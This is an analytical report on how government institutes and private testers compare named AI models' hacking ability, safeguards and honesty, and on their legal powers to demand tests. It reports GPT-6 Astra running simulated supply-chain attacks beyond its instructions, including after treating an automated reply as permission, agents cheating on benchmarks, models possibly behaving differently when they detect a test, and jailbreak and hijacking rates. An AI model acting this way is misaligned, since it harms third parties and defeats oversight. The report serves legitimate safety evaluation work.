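On 28 September AISI reported on a simulation of whether models would attack targets outside their instructions. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, with the cyber classifiers off and no live systems involved. A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

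The two percentages fit 14 and 3 successes if each model had 48 runs, the smallest equal number that produces both. On that assumption, two models with the same underlying success rate would differ this much less than 1% of the time. The difference between OpenAI's newest model and its predecessor is therefore much better supported than the July difference between the companies.

GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked for permission. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally carried out the whole attack. AISI's main doubt was that a model may behave differently when it recognises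 that it is in a simulation.

These results compare OpenAI's models only with one another. The newer model did worse than the older ones, but readers cannot tell whether 29.2% is bad by industry standards. Mythos 5 would have been the obvious model to include, because it accounted for most of the real incident two months earlier. If it had scored 40% in the same simulation, the problem would look common to the leading models, while a score of 2% would have put the pressure on OpenAI alone.

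The September rates also can't be compared with July's, and this includes GPT-5.6 Sol's 3% and 6.3%. In July AISI counted any distinct action outside the rules on the live internet, and in September it counted complete attacks in a simulation.

### The December test

AISI's most recent named result, from 1 December, also covers only OpenAI's models. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI tested those two models and GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, a range that imitates a well-protected company network and has no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

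Small samples matter less when results are this extreme. Twelve successes in 12 runs put the true success rate above about 73%, and luck can't plausibly explain the gap with a model that never succeeded. Success rates don't distinguish the two Astra models, but time and cost do. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

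A misconfigured router in the range let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, although they still had no passwords. All three models presumably had this advantage, so the comparison among them still holds, but their absolute results come from a somewhat easier test than AISI intended. The range had automated protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, responding to the attack.

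AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the institute expects to test other companies' leading models. It also plans to correct the test's starting position and add a second one outside the network. The corrected version will be harder, so if AISI gives it to Anthropic's or Google's models, it will have to run the Astra models on it again. Otherwise the rivals will look weaker than they are.

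Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, used the result to advise organisations to review any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier, without waiting for that comparison. He combined the result with AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to six months, and concluded that downloadable models with similar hacking ability would probably appear during 2027. His advice depends little on which company's closed model reached that ability first.

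### Comparisons still missing

AISI's named cyber results for closed models do not include Google, Meta or xAI. All nine models on its April chart came from OpenAI and Anthropic, as did the five in the cheating study and both models it named in the July incident. AISI still depends on voluntary access, which *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) described as under threat. That dependence may be part of the reason, but AISI announced closer partnerships with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and with Microsoft in May 2026. It has not explained why the cyber comparisons still cover only two developers. GPT-5.5's success therefore showed that two companies had the ability in April, but left open how many others did.

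Biology has no equivalent of the Mythos and GPT-5.5 results. AISI published two biology studies on 26 October. One examined whether filtering the training data of open-weight protein models makes them safer, and the other tested whether leading coding agents could rebuild published biological software. Neither was designed to measure which company's chatbot gives an untrained person the most help with dangerous laboratory work. AISI's 2025 trends report included results on that skill, but without naming the models.

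Safeguards are the other large gap in these comparisons. AISI switched them off for its July, September and December tests to measure what the models could do, so the results don't show which company's public product is harder to misuse. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks even in the best-defended systems, but it has not named the two systems whose defences it compared in its trends report.

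## 2026: comparisons made outside government, and legal powers to test

By December 2026, organisations outside government had published named comparisons of rival companies' models. These filled some of the gaps in AISI's comparisons because they included models from Google and xAI and tested safeguards. Governments get some kinds of access that private testers rarely have, but outside the European Union they have it only because the companies agree.

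### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies used the public API, the interface programmers use to send requests to a model, and each relaxed some of the filters around its own models for the other. The models still had the refusals that their developers had trained into them.

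*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. A version of Claude Opus 4 played the user in long simulated conversations. Claude then scored the behaviour, in almost all cases without information about which model it was scoring. OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily with clearly harmful requests. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too easily).

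OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following their developer's instructions when a user pushed against them. The models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions on tests of factual accuracy, which avoided errors but made them less useful. Jailbreaks worked on them more often than on o3 and o4-mini, although in one scenario the gap with o3 disappeared once OpenAI allowed for its automated grader's mistakes.

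Each company's choice of tests sometimes helped the rival and sometimes hurt it. Anthropic ran the OpenAI models in a scaffold it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of the conversations. But some of Anthropic's scenarios targeted faults it already knew Claude had. One of OpenAI's tests replayed conversations that people had designed to defeat OpenAI's models, which gave Claude an advantage. Both companies warned against treating the scores as exact comparisons.

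Both companies also had a conflict of interest, and they exchanged results before publishing, which may have softened the wording. But Anthropic reported that a competitor's model did as well as its own or better, which suggests that winning wasn't its only aim. A bigger limitation is that the exercise covered only two companies at one moment, and OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out.

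Anthropic expected such closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing, because they took a lot of organising and required expertise in another company's models. OpenAI thought improving shared software and standards would make the next exercise easier, and it named the American and British institutes among the organisations that could be especially useful for this.

### The price of breaking four companies' safeguards

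FAR.AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, launched a ranking of safeguards on 29 July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same 1,500 attacks on flagship models from four companies. A computer assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random from known techniques, and an experienced tester put together the other 500. The attacks carried requests for help in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber attacks. Timm and colleagues counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one area.

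They used the versions that any paying customer could reach, with all the companies' filters in place. The results were:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
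| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

To save money, the testers first tried each attack on eight requests per area. They ran the full set only for attacks that passed this stage and a larger second stage. They also tested the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found no universal jailbreak in those either.

The $14,000 figure is a lower limit, calculated from a search that found no working attacks. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true share of working attacks is probably below 0.3%. The share for Grok 4.5 was 6.3%, at least 20 times as high, but its dollar figure is about 240 times lower. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from what it costs to run the tests on each model, so a model can look safer partly because its developer charges more. A longer search that still found nothing would also have raised the $14,000 limit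 without any change in the model. Timm and colleagues tried other ways of estimating the cost, which changed the amounts but not the ranking of the models.

The ranking is convincing because the gap between hundreds of jailbreaks and none is far too wide to be chance. But it depends on an automated grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, which marked OpenAI's product along with the others. FAR.AI's staff marked 600 answers by hand to check it. The grader had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

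If the grader missed successes evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall below the 75% threshold, so the published counts are probably too low. Missed successes are unlikely to explain the zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI, since attacks on their earlier models had rarely succeeded even in trial runs. They might explain why the expert attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. That looks like an improvement by xAI, but the grader performed worst in biology, where it missed about a third of the successes.

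#### What the ranking leaves out

Timm and colleagues did not check whether the models' answers were correct, so a jailbreak counts the same whether the model gave instructions that would work or detailed ones that would fail. They cite other research that found the most capable models lose little ability when jailbroken, so the answers may well have been useful, but their own results can't confirm this.

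Like AISI's 2024 safeguard results, the ranking leaves out how often models refuse harmless requests. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that companies report this rate alongside their results on shared tests. Without the rate, a buyer can't tell whether Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are well protected or merely overcautious.

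FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, because they cost too much to run at this scale. These tend to be the most effective attacks against the strongest defences, and AISI's automated technique for defeating the best-defended systems is one of them. FAR.AI's failure to break two models therefore does not contradict AISI's finding that every system it had tested by late 2025 had weaknesses. Rohin Shah, who directs safety research at Google DeepMind, objected that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security. He is right, but a model that fails against widely known techniques is unlikely to do better against harder ones.

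#### Who pays FAR.AI

FAR.AI raised more than $30 million in funding commitments in 2025, mostly from philanthropic foundations, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). One funder is the AI Safety Fund, which has the support of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. FAR.AI also tests unreleased models for many developers, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, which its chief executive, Gleave, co-wrote.

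FAR.AI's rules on industry money are stricter than many. It caps income from commercial AI developers at 10% of revenue, according to its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*. It may delay publication to prevent harm, for example until a developer has fixed a flaw, but not to spare a company embarrassment. Google's poor result is some evidence that the industry money did not buy favourable treatment.

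FAR.AI gave each company the full findings before publication, as AISI did in 2024. It then published the names but removed some details of successful attacks. The complete version is available on request to governments, AI institutes, developers and established security researchers. AISI could have used a similar compromise for its own colour-coded results.

### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

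In December 2026 Gray Swan, the company that ran the 2025 attack competition with AISI, launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks. One measures how often agents cheat to get a high score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, 62.8%, according to iAfrica, which drew on reporting by TechCrunch. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time. OpenAI and Anthropic models held the top seven places, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

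The test has 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one of them and never in the others would score 4%. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Opus 5.5 could therefore come from a single scenario, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI's model is more honest. The difference between either of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash is much too large to come from one scenario. AISI's cheating study included no models from Google or xAI, so it could not have revealed this gap.

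Google's models did far better on prompt injection, also called agent hijacking. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon were hijacked within 15 attacks 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, the lowest rates of any models. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was hijacked 94.3% of the time. Either test alone would have given a buyer the wrong impression of Google, although different Gemini models ranked at the top of one list and the bottom of the other.

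Gray Swan has more conflicts of interest than FAR.AI. It sells safety testing to developers, and its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises scores that compare a client's model with its peers. Gray Swan's *Latest News* lists Anthropic and OpenAI among its customers. OpenAI's model came first on the cheating test. Zico Kolter, a Gray Swan founder, is on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*.

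Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. The results don't closely follow its business ties. Nvidia worked with the company on 12 new benchmarks and still came last on prompt injection. But customers that have already tested their models against Gray Swan's attacks could have trained against them, so their good scores may partly reflect practice with one company's style of attack. Developers could gain the same advantage from repeated tests by a government institute.

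### Unreleased models in private hands

METR, the non-profit that supplied some of AISI's agent tasks in 2024, compares models from rival companies in a way that has become a standard measure of progress. It gives named models tasks from the same set and estimates the length of task that each completes half the time. AISI made the same kind of estimate for hacking.

METR gets access to some of those models before the public does. It tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. METR's estimate was at least 16 hours, about the most that its tasks could reliably measure. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5 before the model's launch in August 2025. METR wrote in its GPT-5 report that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. METR has not accepted payment from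 developers for its evaluations, but it has accepted free access and computing credits.

Other private testers see unreleased models too. Participants in Gray Swan's contests attack models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic before their release, according to QOSHE's copy of a Forbes article, *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers*. Irregular, which studied token budgets with AISI, works closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

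Private testers often lack the freedom to publish their findings. FAR.AI says that non-disclosure agreements often stop it from commenting on its tests of unreleased models, but that it will never sign one that limits what it can say about public models. Its ranking therefore covers only public models. Gleave and his co-authors argue that confidentiality agreements suppress reports of weaknesses, and that companies judge the severity of the findings themselves despite having a motive to play it down.

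Some testers also had only days with a new model instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026). A tester with three days may not manage enough runs on a cyber range to tell two capable models apart. Governments may get more time, but they depend on the same launch schedules.

### Which advantages belong to governments

A government's clearest advantage is classified knowledge. In 2024 the American institute brought in experts from the National Security Agency to judge its hacking tasks. FAR.AI's markers specialised in attacking AI models, not in weapons, and they judged whether an answer was specific enough for an expert to assess, not whether it was right. For nuclear weapons, a private organisation couldn't solve this by hiring better experts, because the people who know whether a design would work can't discuss it without official permission.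 A company can hire people with security clearances, but the government decides who gets one and what they may see.

Governments have most, but not all, of the access to models with their safeguards off. The 2025 exercise shows that rivals will relax some filters for each other, but not that a company would give a competitor a model with no trained refusals. Doing so could reveal how the model works and help the competitor copy its capabilities.

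Like governments, METR, FAR.AI and Gray Swan have access to unreleased models from several rival developers. Governments may be better able to publish what they find. AISI, for example, named GPT-6 Astra in the results of a pre-release test. But outsiders can't see whether AISI's agreements let a company object to publication, so this advantage may be smaller than it looks.

Private test questions are common outside government. In 2025 Scale AI, which sells data and testing to AI developers, published a ranking of how well named models resist misuse relevant to national security, and it kept some of the test prompts private. On the public prompts, Scale AI reported risk scores of about 21 for o4-mini and about 74 for DeepSeek's R1. Higher scores mean worse protection. The test also measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, a figure missing from FAR.AI's ranking. Meta had bought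 almost half of Scale AI in June 2025, and Meta's Llama models ranked in the middle of the table.

Like governments, the non-profits METR and FAR.AI have no product to sell. The Center for AI Safety, also a non-profit, launched a dashboard of named models' scores on tests of ability and safety, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Governments have other interests in the result, since they want AI companies to invest in their countries and some want their own companies to beat foreign ones.

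### Whether the combination matters

A supporter of the institutes can concede most of this and still argue that nobody else has everything the testing requires, because testers have to measure a model's abilities and its safeguards together. FAR.AI measured only safeguards. It found that someone could break Grok 4.5's safeguards for about $58, but it did not measure whether the answers would help a terrorist more than a library would.

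AISI could make both measurements on several companies' models, have cleared experts judge the answers, and compare the results. It could also tell the police or the intelligence services what it found without making it public. Companies might trust it with their most dangerous versions because it will never compete with them for customers. When AISI reported in April 2026 that a second company's model had completed AISI's simulated attack, the first company had no influence over the result, and neither company had paid for the test.

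This argument is more accurate about what the institutes could do than about what they have published. AISI has named models when reporting abilities, but it withheld the names when it compared how long different companies' safeguards lasted. FAR.AI has published safeguard results with names. To find out which capable model is least protected, a reader must combine AISI's ability results with FAR.AI's safeguard results, although they came from different tests on partly different models.

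A sceptic can go further and argue that private testers have been more useful to the public than government institutes. They covered more companies, and FAR.AI named the worst performer on safeguards. They could do this because they tested public versions, which required no permission, and AISI could have done the same. The institutes might even be more cautious because they could lose their special access. By this reasoning, a government would get more for its money by paying several independent testers than by running one of its own.

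The sceptic's best evidence is political. The White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers, which showed that a foreign government could try to end a comparison by talking to the developers. CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November, and the commerce secretary's introduction to its report on DeepSeek had added to accusations of national bias. AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office, close to the ministers who also want AI companies to invest in Britain.

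No minister can order METR or FAR.AI to stop publishing, but private testers still face pressure because foundations can withdraw their money and developers can withdraw early access. There are several private testers with different funders, so if Gray Swan favoured a customer, FAR.AI or Scale AI might produce a conflicting result. By contrast, only one government institute in each country has confidential access, so outsiders cannot easily check its results.

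Outsiders have matched the institutes at testing public models and sometimes done better, which supports the sceptic. The evidence suggests the institutes have an advantage in testing unreleased models for dangerous abilities, especially in biology and nuclear weapons, because private organisations lack either the version they need or people who can judge its answers. That advantage is secure only if the institutes can insist on access and publish what they find.

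### Who can insist on a test

In December 2026 the European Union was the only one of the three governments compared here with a legal power to demand access to a company's general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Britain and the United States relied on agreements:

| Arrangement | Who may test | Can the developer refuse? | What may the tester publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office, or independent experts it appoints | Only at the risk of a fine | Findings that respect the legal duty to protect trade secrets and security |
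| British agreements | AISI | Yes | No public rule, though AISI has published named results |
| CAISI's agreements | CAISI | Yes | The agreements are not public |
| White House accord | An auditor that each company hires | Yes, since the accord is voluntary | No known duty to publish comparable scores |
| Pledges on embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators whom a company admits | Yes | Whatever the company and the evaluator agree |

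#### The European Union

The rules for general-purpose models in the EU's 2024 AI Act took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model to check whether its developer is obeying the law, when documents alone can't settle the question, or to investigate Europe-wide risks from the most powerful models.

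The Commission can ask for access through an API or by other technical means, including the source code. Its request must give a reason and a deadline. A company that fails to provide access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the testing, so a body like METR or FAR.AI could in principle test models under the Commission's legal powers.

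Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and anyone working for it to protect confidential business information, trade secrets and security interests. It does not clearly forbid the Commission from publishing scores for named models. A test result that the Commission produced itself is not obviously the company's secret, and the article leaves room for public warnings. But a company could argue that detailed results reveal how its product works, and the threat of a lawsuit might lead officials to publish less. The Act also does not instruct the Commission to rank models. To compare them, the Commission would have to run the same tests on several developers' models, using a power designed for investigating one developer at a time.

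The AI Act applies to models that a company has put on the European market and generally exempts earlier research and testing. The Commission therefore can't count on using Article 92 to obtain a model weeks before its launch, when comparing it with rivals would be most useful for preventing harm. A developer can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024. For models released before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

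The Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025 to help companies show that they follow the AI Act, fills part of the gap. Most of the leading American developers signed at least its safety chapter, though Meta refused. Signatories promise to bring in independent outside evaluators for their most powerful models in many cases. Each company chooses its own evaluator, so two companies could satisfy the code with tests whose results can't be compared.

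#### Britain and the United States

In September 2025, AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models as "voluntary collaborations". Its later partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft did not change the law, so a company can still decline or stop a test without breaking any British rule. AISI's publication record suggests that the agreements allow it to publish named results at least sometimes, but no public document gives the conditions.

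CAISI's agreements are similar and cover most of the leading American developers, including the two that FAR.AI ranked worst. CAISI therefore has the access it needs to compare all of these developers' models, including with safeguards removed. It has not published any commitment to release the results.

On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed an accord at the White House covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and not legally binding. Having separate auditors would not make the companies' models comparable unless the auditors agreed on the same tests.

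On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Evaluators working inside a developer might see checkpoints, training records and failed tests that visiting testers don't. An organisation would need people in both companies to see such material from both. It could then run the same tests on their unreleased models, as the British and American institutes do, but it would still need each company's consent to publish the comparison.
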